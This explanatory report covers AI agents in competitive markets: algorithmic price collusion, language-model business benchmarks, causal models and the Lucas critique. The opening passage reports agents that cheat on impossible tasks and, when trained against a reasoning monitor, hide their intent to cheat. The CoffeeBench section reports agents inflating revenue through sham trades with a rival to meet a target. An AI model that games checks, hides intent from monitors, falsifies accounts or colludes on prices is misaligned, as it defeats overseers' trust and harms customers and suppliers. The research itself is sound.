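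Agents may still score higher by cheating even when auditors catch nearly every cheat. On an impossible task, an honest agent scores 0. If an undetected cheat scores 1, and auditors catch 95% of cheats and score them 0, cheating scores 0.05 on average. Penalizing the cheats they catch would make honesty score higher, but it would also reward agents for hiding their cheating. Vaid cites a study by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which researchers trained agents against a monitor that read their reasoning. Under strong optimization, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing down their intention to cheat. Giving agents credit for correctly reporting a faulty test would avoid the need for a penalty, but someone would have to check the reports.

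A fall in detected cheating is therefore hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that outside evaluators cannot settle this by testing a model before release, and that they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

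## Pricing algorithms and AI-run firms in competition

When firms let software set their prices, each firm's learned policy becomes part of the environment the others learn in. The two shops would each earn 36 a week if both charged 6, compared with 32 at the equilibrium price of 4. But if one shop undercuts the other by charging 4.5, it earns 40.5 and its rival earns 27. Prices therefore tend to fall back to 4 unless something discourages undercutting.

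### How pricing programs learn to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple programs can learn to discourage it without any instruction to do so. Their sellers used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much each action will earn in the long run in each state. In this market, the state consists of the prices both sellers charged in the last round. After charging p in state s and earning r, the program moves its estimate Q(s, p) part of the way towards

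r + γ · max Q(s', p'),

where s' is the new state, γ is the discount factor and the maximum covers every price p' the program could charge next.

The sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one undercut the other, both charged less for a limited time as punishment, then gradually returned to high prices. The result also held when costs or demand differed between sellers, when the number of sellers changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

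The two shops could follow a policy of this kind:

| Last week's prices | This week's price |
|---|---|
| both 6 | 6 |
| both 5 | 6 |
| both 4 | 5 |
| anything else | 4 |

A shop that undercuts its rival by charging 4.5 gains 4.5 in the first week. Both shops then charge 4 for one week and 5 for the next, which costs the undercutter 4 and then 1 compared with staying at 6. With a discount factor of 0.95 a week, these losses are worth about 4.7, so undercutting doesn't quite pay. If the rival went straight back to 6, undercutting would pay every time.

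### Opponents from another training run

The sellers needed about 1.5 million rounds to learn this, according to Luo, Schoepflin and Wang's *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026). That would take about 43 years at one price change every 15 minutes, the interval the paper gives for Amazon's automatic pricing. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that newer algorithms based on neural networks learned to collude sooner than Q-learning in a subset of runs. Still, a firm would probably train its program in a simulation before using it against rivals' programs that were trained elsewhere.

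Suppose the first shop follows the policy in the table. The second shop's program learned a different policy, which charges 5.5 if both shops charged 5.5 last week and 4 otherwise. The first shop opens at 6 and the second at 5.5, so both drop to 4. The first then raises its price to 5, but the second stays at 4, so the first returns to 4 and repeats the cycle forever. It earns an average of 31 a week, which is less than it would earn at equilibrium. Each program would have kept prices high against a copy of itself.

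*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes a "stranger test", which pairs sellers from separate training runs and switches learning off. The two should still coordinate if each has learned a collusive strategy of its own, but not if each has only learned to fit its training partner. Luo and colleagues found that Q-learners from separate runs could earn less than competitive profits when they did not adapt. Earlier studies found that when learning was switched on, collusion returned after roughly 40,000 rounds, or 14 months at Amazon's pace.

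Luo and colleagues then asked whether firms would choose colluding programs in the first place:

1. They trained 1,000 Q-learning policies in 500 pairs.
2. They sorted the policies by how well they colluded with their training partners and how well they did against a best-responding opponent.
3. They combined the policies with fast or slow learning rates and matched strangers against each other for 10,000 rounds, about three months.
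4. They treated the choice of program as a game and looked for its equilibria.

The collusion index used to measure the results is 0% at competitive profits and 100% at the highest joint profits. If both shops charged 5, for example, each would earn 35 and the index would be 75%. Programs that had trained together could exceed 80%. Among programs that had not, with equal costs, one equilibrium reached about 70% and another about 50%. So collusion can continue when a program faces a new opponent, at least when each firm picks its program with the others' choices in mind.

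Collusion broke down when the sellers had unequal costs. The seller with lower costs did best with a competitive program, and its rival chose one that was hard to exploit. Calvano and colleagues had measured an index of 75.9% with even more unequal costs, but their sellers all used the same learning settings. Collusion also weakened when programs started with pessimistic estimates, as they might if their owners expected rivals to compete.

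The index averages over both sellers, so exploitation can look like collusion. If one seller charges 6 and the other undercuts at 4.5, they earn 33.75 on average, which gives an index of 44%.

Luo and colleagues also tested language models over 50 rounds with four possible prices. GPT-5 mini usually charged the competitive price when it had no record of earlier play and no advice on strategy. Versions with a record of play against a cooperative opponent came close to full collusion. One version had played tit-for-tat and was instructed to predict its rival's behavior and respond. Against some rivals, it brought prices back up after long spells of competition by repeatedly trying high prices, much as in opponent shaping.

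### High prices without punishment

Prices can also stay high because neither program has learned that undercutting is profitable. Suppose both shops charge 4 one week and both charge 6 the next. Each sells 8 units at 4 and 6 units at 6. An oblivious program, which fits demand to its own price alone, fits the line q = 12 − p and calculates that 6 is the best price. Both shops settle at 6. Neither would punish the other for undercutting, and either would earn 40.5 instead of 36 if it alone cut its price to 4.5.

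*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves a similar result for Q-learning. Sellers reach high prices with positive probability and stay there forever, and the behaviour they learn need not include any punishment. Tests that look for punishment can therefore miss these high prices. Remedies that target the threat of punishment, such as the CURB method in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), could have the same problem.

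More experimentation may help. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that one earlier study found no collusion between Q-learners that explored enough at random. In the example, a shop that varied its price independently of its rival would soon discover that 4.5 earns more. The 2024 paper also distinguishes collusion, in which firms' joint behaviour sustains high prices, from high algorithmic prices in general. Customers pay the same in either case, but a regulator who wants to lower prices needs to know whether the firms are colluding.

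### Language models that choose quantities

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce and the total determines a single price, so they can raise the price by producing less. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) let language models choose both output and cost-reducing investment. The models received their own past results, the price and total output, but not the market's equations or the kind of rival they faced.

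| GPT-4's opponents | Runs | Result (equilibrium price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One firm that always plays the equilibrium | 3 | GPT-4 found the best response every time |
| One firm that best-responds to the last round | 3 | average prices of 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01 |
| Another GPT-4 | 9 | average prices from 1.1 to over 1.8 |
| Four other firms run by GPT-4 | 3 | average prices from 1.12 to 1.32 |

In the market with five firms, the four largest restricted their output. The smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than at equilibrium and earned over twice its equilibrium profit. When best-responding programs replaced the two largest firms, the price fell almost to the equilibrium level.

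Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the models restricted output deliberately. They note that the models invested close to the best amount, and that two firms that switched to best responses would have reached equilibrium in about three rounds. Neither argument is conclusive. The best investment was nearly always the maximum allowed, which is easier to find than the best output. The equilibrium calculation shows where a different decision rule would have led, but not why the models did not follow that rule. A useful test would be to make one firm increase its output for a few rounds and see whether its rival retaliates.

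### Language models that run whole firms

Several benchmarks from 2026 test language models on running a whole business, which involves many decisions besides pricing. The models' weights stay fixed during these tests, so the agents adapt only through what they can read, such as their notes, accounts and market data.

In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) put eight firms, each run by a different model, in one market for 500 simulated days. Every seven days, the models revise prices, stock, advertising, research and other decisions. To measure a model's influence, the researchers replace it with a fixed rule and rerun the market from the same starting conditions while the other seven firms adapt. This separates the model's own gain from its effect on its rivals. By this measure, if two shops both charge 6 and one cuts its price to 4.5, that shop gains 4.5 and its rival loses 9.

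The table gives averages over three runs, in thousands of dollars, compared with the fixed rule.

| Model | Own gain | Effect on the seven rivals | Effect on the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 116 | 350 | 467 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 132 | −221 | −90 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23 | 134 | 157 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14 | −98 | −84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −53 | 109 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −55 | −518 | −573 |
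| Claude Sonnet 5 | −327 | −131 | −458 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −460 | −180 | −640 |

GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the rule slightly more than GPT-6 Astra did, but at its rivals' expense. It took more customer orders, and on average its rivals lost more revenue than they saved by spending less. With Astra in the market, rivals saved more than they lost in revenue. Yan and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation.

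Rivals adapt in this benchmark, so replacing one firm can change every later decision of the other seven, which makes the results noisy. Of the 56 effects of one model on another, only four were larger than their standard deviation across five runs. Astra's gain and its positive effect on the market are more reliable because they appeared in all three main runs, although the market as a whole still lost money. Only three of the eight models made a profit on average, and the fixed rule did better than the other five models.

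*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models, each running one shop that bought from suppliers and sold to other businesses. Products and supplier terms came from real listings on Alibaba.com. The simulator runs the competitors, which change their prices, stock and advertising on their own, and no other language model takes part. The benchmark therefore tests how an agent copes with drift and programmed rivals, but not how it copes with rivals as capable as itself.

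The models' average final net worth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488. The models lost money in 51% of runs, and only four kept their starting capital in every run. The best strategy designed by human experts earned more than twice as much as the best model's average. It updated its estimates of demand from sales and public data and moved money to whatever was selling. It used only information the agents could see, but its designers presumably knew the simulator better than any agent did.

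In *Market-Bench* (2026), Zheng, Duan and colleagues had 20 models compete as retailers in one market. The models bid against each other for stock, set prices and wrote slogans, and a slogan's similarity to a buyer's hidden profile affected whether that buyer noticed the shop. Over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of 36,589 on starting funds of 22,500, while many models barely broke even. Qwen3 30B-A3B never submitted a valid bid. The retailers could react to each other's published prices and sales, but a run lasted only six steps, and the researchers kept the economy stationary. The results are therefore better evidence of how well a model starts than of how well it adapts.

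### Inflated accounts in a coffee market

*CoffeeBench* (2026), by Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, simulates a supply chain with two farms, two roasters and two retailers. The model being tested runs one roaster for 90 days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms, including the competing roaster, and they bargain and adapt as the market develops.

Eight models had three runs each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, $15,925 on average, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $5,577. Three models earned less than a roaster that followed simple written rules, which made $3,163. Sonnet offered farmers about 15% less than they asked and ended up paying about $4 a kilogram, while other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues note that much of Sonnet's lead came at the farms' expense rather than from creating extra value for the market.

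They then ran 30-day markets in which both roasters had a target that no model had reached in that time without being given one. In one experiment, the target was $20,000 of revenue. Astra, running the first roaster, proposed that the two firms sell each other coffee at an inflated price. When Astra also ran the second, each firm sold the other 30 kg at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, with 90 days to pay. Each booked $30,000 of revenue, although no payment was due until after the experiment ended.

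Another experiment set a target of $8,000 in net income. Two Astra agents each sold the other a kilogram of green coffee, which had cost about $7, for $12,000. Each sale counted as profit immediately, while the coffee each firm bought stayed in its accounts as stock worth $12,000. This stopped working when the simulator revalued stock at market prices at the end. The table gives the number of runs, out of three, with an inflated exchange.

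| Model running the second roaster | Revenue target | Income target, no revaluation | Income target, with revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Revaluation closed one loophole, but the two Astra agents found another. They stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price revaluation allowed.

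The scheme required the rival's help, so competition did not cause this misconduct in the way that *Moloch's Bargain* suggests it does for persuasive messages. Sonnet faced the same target and refused every time. The prompt also came close to inviting the scheme, with a threat to replace any agent that missed the revenue target, a statement that no other measure mattered for its evaluation, and complete freedom over the method. Adding one sentence that warned of an audit or banned fraud stopped the inflated trades. Without a target, no tested model traded with its rival roaster.

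### When forecasts come true and firms stop exploring

Accurate accounts can also mislead an agent. Suppose a shop's program estimates that home delivery would bring in 20 a week, when it would bring in 50. The program forecasts that its ordinary trade will earn 32, and it does. This forecast is right every week, so nothing in the results shows that the delivery estimate is wrong, and the program never tries delivery.

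In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's choice is the best one given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens but may be wrong about actions nobody takes. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a 2026 paper in the journal *Strategy Science*, proves that a market will approach such an equilibrium if every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model. The proof allows for an enormous number of possible business models and for agents that experiment as long as they expect it to be worthwhile. New business models still become rare long before the agents have tried every possibility.

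A manager could restart the search by adding a business model that the agents had not considered, but the more the firm already earns, the less reason the manager has to do so. Suppose a trial costs 80 and has a one-in-four chance of raising a shop's earnings to 40 a week for the following year. On average, the trial would add 104 to the year's earnings of a shop that now earns 32 a week, but only 52 for a shop that earns 36, which is less than the trial costs. A manager in a market where programs keep both prices at 6 would therefore leave things as they are.

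The theorem describes idealised agents, so we cannot use it to predict how soon real firms would stop exploring. It also assumes that people can think of business models outside an AI agent's catalogue. AI systems may lack this ability, perhaps because they do not reason about causes, but this is disputed.

### From simulations to real markets

Simulated markets let researchers change one firm and keep the starting conditions the same, which no real market allows. But these experiments are expensive, and most have few runs. A 90-day run of CoffeeBench costs $124 on average, and each model was run three times. Sonnet's average was $1,556 higher than Astra's, but the standard error of Sonnet's average was about $2,000, so either model could be the better roaster.

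The customers are simulated as well, so an agent that learns what they want has learned its designers' assumptions about them. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026), ten simulated users chose between competing AI systems and came to prefer the ones that had answered their questions correctly, while the systems themselves did not adapt. Kim and colleagues suggest that a newcomer struggles to win the share its quality implies if a few systems already dominate. Their example gives little support for this, because the newcomer won 12.0% of queries when its test score implied 13.2%.

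Results also go out of date quickly. Deshpande and Jacobson's experiments used GPT-4, a 2023 model. Luo and colleagues could not reproduce Fish and colleagues' finding that language models collude without special preparation, because the original models were no longer available. Claude Sonnet 5 came eighth of nine in CEO Arena and its successor came first in CoffeeBench, but the two markets differ too much to tell how much of the difference in rank is due to the new model.

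Field evidence on language models running competing firms is still scarce, but economists have studied simpler pricing software. The best-known evidence comes from German petrol stations. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), margins in local markets with two stations rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This suggests that the software affected how the stations competed, since we would expect a lone adopter to benefit too if the software only helped stations judge demand. But stations chose whether to adopt, so other changes may have contributed.

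*Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites Musolff (2022), who found patterns in Amazon sellers' prices consistent with tacit collusion, and Brown and MacKay (2023), who found that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. Faster pricing could raise prices without collusion, because a shop whose rival always responds quickly is in effect a Stackelberg leader. In the pricing example, both shops then charge more than 4.

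None of this confirms that real programs learn to punish as Calvano and colleagues' did. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* points out that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. Tacit coordination without communication is generally lawful, as *Learning to Charge More* explains, and so are high prices set by programs that never communicate. The cases that have reached American courts so far involve agreements. In one, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on their prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. Two owners whose programs settled on a price of 6 because the programs happened to change prices in the same weeks would not have made an agreement.

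## Which relations survive when a rival changes its policy

Suppose that in the market with two shops, the rival matches the shop's price every week. The rival's price r then equals the shop's price p, so the shop's sales of 12 - 2p + r simplify to 12 - p. A program that fits sales to the shop's own price finds this line, calculates that revenue of p(12 - p) peaks at a price of 6, and forecasts revenue of 36 a week. The forecast is right as long as the rival keeps matching.

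Then the rival switches to its best response, which is 4.5 against a price of 6. The shop now sells 4.5 units and earns 27, a quarter less than its program predicted. Customers respond to the two prices exactly as before, so q = 12 - 2p + r still predicts sales perfectly. The program went wrong because its fitted slope of -1 combined two effects. Raising the shop's price by 1 reduces its sales by 2, but under the matching rule the rival also raised its price by 1, which brought 1 sale back.

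### Observing a price and setting one

A causal model keeps these effects apart. It describes how a system would behave under interventions as well as how it behaves when nobody interferes. For the matching period, the model needs two mechanisms:

r = p (the rival's rule)

q = 12 - 2p + r (the customers' response)

An intervention changes one mechanism from outside and leaves the others unchanged. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hard interventions, which fix a variable at a value, from soft ones, which give it a new mechanism. A regulator who orders the rival to charge 4.5 makes a hard intervention. Replacing r = p with the best response r = (12 + p)/4 is a soft intervention.

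Observing a variable and setting it can lead to different predictions. In the records, whenever the rival charged 4.5, the shop also charged 4.5 and sold 7.5 units. If a regulator sets the rival's price at 4.5 while the shop stays at 6, the shop sells only 4.5 units. The usual notation for the regulator's order is do(r = 4.5).

Under the matching rule, 12 - p correctly predicts the shop's sales when it sets its own price. If the shop sets a price of 4.5, the rival follows and sales are 7.5, just as in the records. The records of the two oblivious programs that happened to change their prices in the same weeks had the same line, but there it was never a correct causal prediction. If one of those shops had cut its price from 6 to 4.5, the other would have stayed at 6, and the first would have sold 9 units instead of 7.5.

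Some questions are about what would have happened in a particular week. Suppose chance raises or lowers sales a little, and the shop sold 5 units in a week when it charged 6 and the rival charged 4.5. The demand equation gives 4.5 units at those prices, so chance added 0.5. If the shop had charged 5 that week and the rival had still charged 4.5, the shop would have sold 6.5 units plus the same 0.5, or 7 units. This is a counterfactual, and it requires a model of the chance element as well as the mechanisms.

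### Invariance

A mechanism is invariant under a kind of change if such changes don't alter it. The demand equation is invariant under changes in the rival's pricing rule if customers care only about the two prices. The opening of the bypass did alter it, lowering the 12 in the equation to 10.

The demand equation stays the same when the rival changes its pricing rule only if customers keep responding to prices in the same way. If the rival advertises that it will match any price, some customers may stop comparing the shops. They might start again when the promise ends, and then the equation's coefficients would change along with the rival's policy.

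### What the matching period cannot reveal

Every demand equation of the form 12 + bp + cr with b + c = -1 perfectly fits the records from the matching period. These three equations all meet that condition, but they predict different demand when the rival cuts its price to 4.5 and the shop stays at 6.

| Demand equation | Sales when both charge 6 | Sales at 6 against 4.5 | Takings at 6 against 4.5 |
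|---|---|---|---|
| 12 - p | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 12 - 2p + r | 6 | 4.5 | 27 |
| 12 - 3p + 2r | 6 | 3 | 18 |

To choose between them, the shop needs one price to change without the other changing too. A longer record of the same kind would not help, and random changes in the shop's price would not help either if the rival matched each one at once.

The shop could, for example, change its price and count sales before the rival responds. If it charged 6 while the rival still charged 4, it would sell 4 units, compared with 6 when both charge 6. A drop of 2 in the rival's price therefore reduces the shop's sales by 2, so c is 1 and b is -2. An accident that changes only the rival's price, such as a misprinted label, would provide the same information.

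Small departures from matching may not be enough to estimate c precisely. Suppose luck adds random variation to weekly sales with a standard deviation of 1, and the rival misses an exact match by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 weeks, the standard error of c is about 1, as large as the coefficient. If the misses had a standard deviation of 1, the standard error would be 0.1.

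Once the shop knows b and c, it can predict its sales at any pair of prices, but it still has to predict the rival's price. If it also knew that the rival would best-respond, it could charge the Stackelberg price of 30/7 and earn 32.14 instead of 27.

### The Lucas critique

Macroeconomists had a similar problem with the models that governments used to choose policies. These models contained equations for consumption, investment and wages, fitted to past data. To compare policies, economists put different taxes or interest rates into the equations and left the equations alone. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such comparisons were invalid. The argument, now called the Lucas critique, has three premises:

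1. The equations of an economic model describe the decisions of people and firms, who do what is best for them in their circumstances.
2. What is best for them depends on how they expect prices, taxes and other things that matter to them to behave.
3. A change in government policy changes how those things behave.

A change in policy therefore changes the true relations that the equations describe, so the critique applies even to a model that fitted the past perfectly.

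The main example was the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas described an economy in which the same pattern appears in the data but the government cannot use it in this way. His model is about output, which generally rises when unemployment falls.

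In this economy, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. If a baker can sell bread for 2% more than she expected, either bread has become more valuable compared with other goods, which is a reason to bake more, or all prices have risen, which is not. She has to guess from experience. If half the variation in unexpected price changes usually comes from her own market, she acts as if bread has gained 1%. Adding up all sellers gives

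output above normal = θβ × (inflation - expected inflation).

Here β measures how strongly sellers respond to a gain they believe is real, and depends on tastes and technology. The other factor is

θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²),

where τ² is the variance of price changes in individual markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected.

Suppose that θ is ½, β is 1 and inflation has averaged 2%. Output was 1% above normal in years with 4% inflation, so a government might decide to keep inflation at 4%. Once sellers expect 4%, output returns to normal. The government can also change the slope if its policy becomes more erratic. If σ² triples, θ falls to ¼ and each percentage point of surprise inflation raises output half as much as before. In this model, β and τ² stay the same under the new policy, as the customers' response did in the shop example, while expected inflation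 and θ change, as the rival's rule did.

Lucas also calculated how large such errors could be for a tax credit on investment. An earlier study by Hall and Jorgenson had treated changes in the credit as permanent. But firms have more reason to buy machines now if they expect the credit to end next year. With the study's interest and depreciation rates, a credit that firms expect to be brief can raise the stock of machines they want about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one, the effect is about 4.5 times as large as for a permanent one. Both calculations assume that firms can adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected the second effect to be somewhat smaller with more realistic delays.

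### Modelling goals in place of habits

Lucas's remedy was to treat a policy as a rule and estimate how people's behaviour depends on it. This means modelling people's goals, constraints and knowledge, then working out their best decisions under the new rule. The method works only if people understand the change. Lucas did not think anyone could predict responses to a series of unannounced decisions, and concluded that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses must tell them what the policy is.

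For the shops, the remedy would be to model the rival's goal instead of its habit r = p. If the rival wants the highest takings this week, its rule is (12 + p)/4. But then it would never have matched a price of 6, since charging 4.5 would have earned it 40.5 instead of 36. A rival that looks further ahead might match because matching leads the shop to charge 6 rather than 4, and it might stop if it planned to close or needed cash. To predict the switch, the shop would have to know how far ahead the rival looks, and it cannot learn that from sales figures from the matching period.

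The remedy has a deeper problem. If people know that a government may replace its rule, they will already have allowed for this, so their past behaviour was not simply a response to the old rule. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing that the logic of the Lucas critique also applies to the remedy. Grossman proposes modelling the government's choice of policy too. In a market, this would mean modelling why the rival chose its rule and when it would choose another.

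### What forecast failures show

The econometrician David Hendry makes the best-developed objection in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (2000). He argues that large forecast failures mainly come from unexpected shifts in averages, such as a fall in the normal growth rate. Changes in how people react to events, which the critique predicts, often have little effect on forecasts.

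In the shop example, suppose the shop has varied its price between 3.5 and 4.5, with an average of 4, and the rival switches from matching to best-responding. At a price of 4, both rules lead the rival to charge 4. At 4.5, the shop now sells 7.125 units instead of 7.5, and at 3.5 it sells 8.875 instead of 8.5. Its average sales don't change, and the weekly errors are small enough to be mistaken for ordinary variation in sales. The line fitted before the switch fails badly only if the shop then raises its price to 6.

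In Hendry's simulation, two variables each depended on both variables' previous values. Halfway through 120 observations, three of the four coefficients changed sign, but the variables' averages stayed at zero. Even when the analyst knew where to look for a break, standard tests detected the change in fewer than a quarter of 1,000 runs.

Hendry also questions whether people behave as the second premise says. In an economy with unexpected shifts, they cannot know how every relevant event affects the future, so they may do better with a simple rule such as expecting the latest growth rate to continue. In a comparison of forecasts for Norway, the central bank's model did best over the full twelve quarters, but a rule of this kind won most often when the researchers divided them into three shorter periods. People who rely on such a rule need not change it when government policy changes, although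 their forecasts will change. The same would be true of a rival whose program matches prices by a fixed rule. The shop's fitted line would then hold until the rival's owner replaced the program.

The third premise also needs a qualification. Hendry argues that when a government changes a tax rate as its existing rule allows, a model containing that tax may predict the result correctly. A 1978 model of British consumer spending, which Hendry co-developed, included adjustments for changes in purchase tax. He says these adjustments later predicted the effects of introducing VAT and of doubling it in 1979.

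Hendry cites Ericsson and Irons (1995) as evidence that the changes Lucas predicted seldom appear in practice. Hendry's own simulation weakens this evidence by showing that tests can easily miss such changes. He acknowledges this and warns that policy advice from a model fitted across an undetected break may have the wrong sign. The objections are therefore strongest against using Lucas's critique to explain forecast failures. Lucas had accepted that the models could forecast well in the short run, and was mainly concerned with what they implied about new policies.

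Models built on goals and expectations can be wrong too. Hendry points out that several macroeconomic models were presented as containing people's rational expectations, meaning the best forecasts anyone could make with the available information. Because the models contradicted one another, at most one could have been right. *Imperfect Knowledge* (Hendry, 2017), a later set of slides, quotes a *Financial Times* columnist's complaint that New Keynesian models, a later family of this kind, rarely pick up big economic shifts. A columnist's opinion is weak evidence, but the argument from contradiction doesn't depend on it. A shop that models its rival using the wrong goal may predict worse than one that models the rival's habit.

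### Decision rules as variables

The definition of an intervention assumes that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. In a game, this assumption fails whenever a player chooses its rule in response to the other mechanisms. If the shop announces that it will always charge 5, a best-responding rival changes its own pricing.

Hammond and colleagues handle this with causal games, which are causal graphs with a variable for each chance event, each decision and each player's payoff. An arrow into a decision shows what the player knows when making it. Hammond and colleagues then add a variable for the mechanism behind each variable. For a decision, this mechanism is the player's decision rule. Arrows between the added variables show what each player takes into account when choosing a rule, such as the customers' response and the other players' rules.

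These arrows can form a loop, for example when each shop best-responds to the other. A solution is then a set of mutually consistent rules. If all players best-respond, the solutions are the game's Nash equilibria.

The diagram also shows which facts a player can ignore. If the shop knows the rival's current rule, it can choose its own price without knowing the rival's costs, but it needs those costs to predict what rule the rival would choose next.

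### If the rival learns of the change

In a causal game, the effect of a change depends on whether the other players know about it when they choose their rules. If they don't, the analyst solves the original game and then makes the change. If they do, the analyst makes the change first and then solves the new game. The results below are for the two shops, with a rival that best-responds to what it knows.

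| Change in the shop's price | Shop earns if the rival doesn't know | Shop earns if the rival knows |
|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 5 | 30 | 31.25 |
| From 6 to 4.5 | 33.75 | 32.06 |

The shop would like its rival to know about the price rise, because the rival then raises its own price from 4 to 4.25. It would prefer to keep the price cut secret, because a rival that knows about it lowers its own price from 4.5 to about 4.13.

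Hammond and colleagues' main example is a hiring game. Half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A job is worth 5 to a worker, and university costs 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker, but it sees only whether a worker went to university. In one equilibrium, every worker goes to university because the firm would hire at most 60% of any who didn't.

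Suppose a lottery with even odds decides who goes to university. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it keeps its old rule and workers end up with at most 3.25 on average. If it does know, it hires everyone, because it can no longer learn anything about a worker from a degree, and the average rises to 4.25.

In practice, often only some players can see a change. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the method to these cases. They prove that any intervention in a causal game is a combination of four basic operations: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing a variable. Each player then chooses its rule based on the changes it can see.

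Both shops are charging 4 when the bypass lowers the 12 in their demand equations to 10. If neither shop knows about the change, both stay at 4 and earn 24 each. If both know, they move to the new equilibrium price of 3.33 and earn about 22.2 each. If only one knows, it charges 3.5 and earns 24.5, while the other stays at 4 and earns 22.

### Which facts about rivals the answer needs

To answer such questions, an analyst has to supply several facts about the other players:

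- what each of them can see before deciding
- what each of them wants, including the costs they face
- how they choose their rules, whether by best-responding, by settling for a good enough result or in some other way
- whether they know about the change.

The basic version also assumes that all players know the parameters of the game, such as how customers respond to prices. Even when all these facts are known, a game may have several equilibria. In that case, Hammond and colleagues give a set of possible answers, which the analyst can narrow only by assuming more about which equilibrium the players will reach.

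The method cannot check these facts by itself. If the shop wrongly assumes that a price-matching rival best-responds each week, it will charge 4.29 and earn 33.06 instead of charging 6 and earning 36.

Solving the game correctly can also be difficult. Hammond and colleagues apply their method to British home insurance, using data from 2013 to 2018. Two firms each pay £206 to supply a policy that customers value at £296. Of the customers, 72% are willing to switch firms, which costs them £38, and the rest never switch. The firms charge new customers £206 and renewing customers £244. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, had proposed making firms charge both groups the same price, and expected customers to benefit.

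In the model, the firms know about the ban and change their prices to £288 and £250, so an average customer's gain from being insured falls from £52 to about £23. But these prices don't appear to be an equilibrium. The firm that charges £288 has 60 of every 100 customers, and those willing to switch are indifferent between staying and leaving. If they leave, the firm earns about £1,380 from the customers who remain, but it could keep all 60 and earn £4,860 by charging £287. If they stay, the other firm earns £1,760 from its 40 customers at £250, but it could charge £288 without losing any of them and earn £3,280. Either way, one of the firms would change its price, so the calculation does not show that the ban would leave customers worse off.

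## Whether a robust agent must have a causal model

A causal model would have warned the shop that its forecast depended on the rival's matching rule. Some researchers go further and claim that any agent that copes with enough changes must have such a model, even if nobody built one into it. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causal models, has argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. Applied to competition, the argument has these steps:

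1. When conditions drift or a rival changes its policy, the change is an intervention on the process that produces the agent's results.
2. An agent that earns nearly as much as possible under a large enough set of interventions has learned a causal model of that process.
3. An agent that is robust in competition earns nearly as much as possible under such a set.
4. Therefore, an agent that is robust in competition has learned a causal model.

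The second step has the best support, because *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves it for one class of decisions. People often cite Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" (1970) for the same conclusion, but under that theorem a policy that takes the same action in every situation would count as a model of its environment.

### How choices can reveal causes

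Suppose the rival shop holds a sale on half of all days. The street is busy on 80% of sale days and on 30% of other days. The records would look the same whether sales draw crowds or the rival tends to hold sales when the street is busy.

Each morning, before she knows how busy the street will be, the owner of the first shop decides whether to hire an assistant. An assistant gains her 10 on a busy day and costs her 10 on a quiet one. A city official now announces that tomorrow he will order the rival to hold a sale with probability q, and will otherwise close the road, which keeps the street quiet. If sales draw crowds, hiring earns on average

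q(0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) − 10(1 − q) = 16q − 10.

This is positive when q is above 0.625, so an owner who always makes the best choice switches to hiring at that value. An observer who knows what an assistant is worth to her, but has never seen the street, can use the switching point to calculate the chance that an ordered sale leads to a busy street. If she switches at q, that chance is 1/(2q), which is 80% when q is 0.625.

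The official could also forbid the sale. The owner would not hire under a ban, so the observer has to combine it with something that fills the street, such as a festival. She switches when the probability of the ban is 0.714, which implies a 30% chance of a busy street under the ban.

| | If sales draw crowds | If crowds prompt sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a busy street after an ordered sale | 80% | 55% |
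| Chance of a busy street after a ban on sales | 30% | 55% |
| Owner's choice after an ordered sale | hires | hires |
| Owner's choice after a ban on sales | does not hire | hires |

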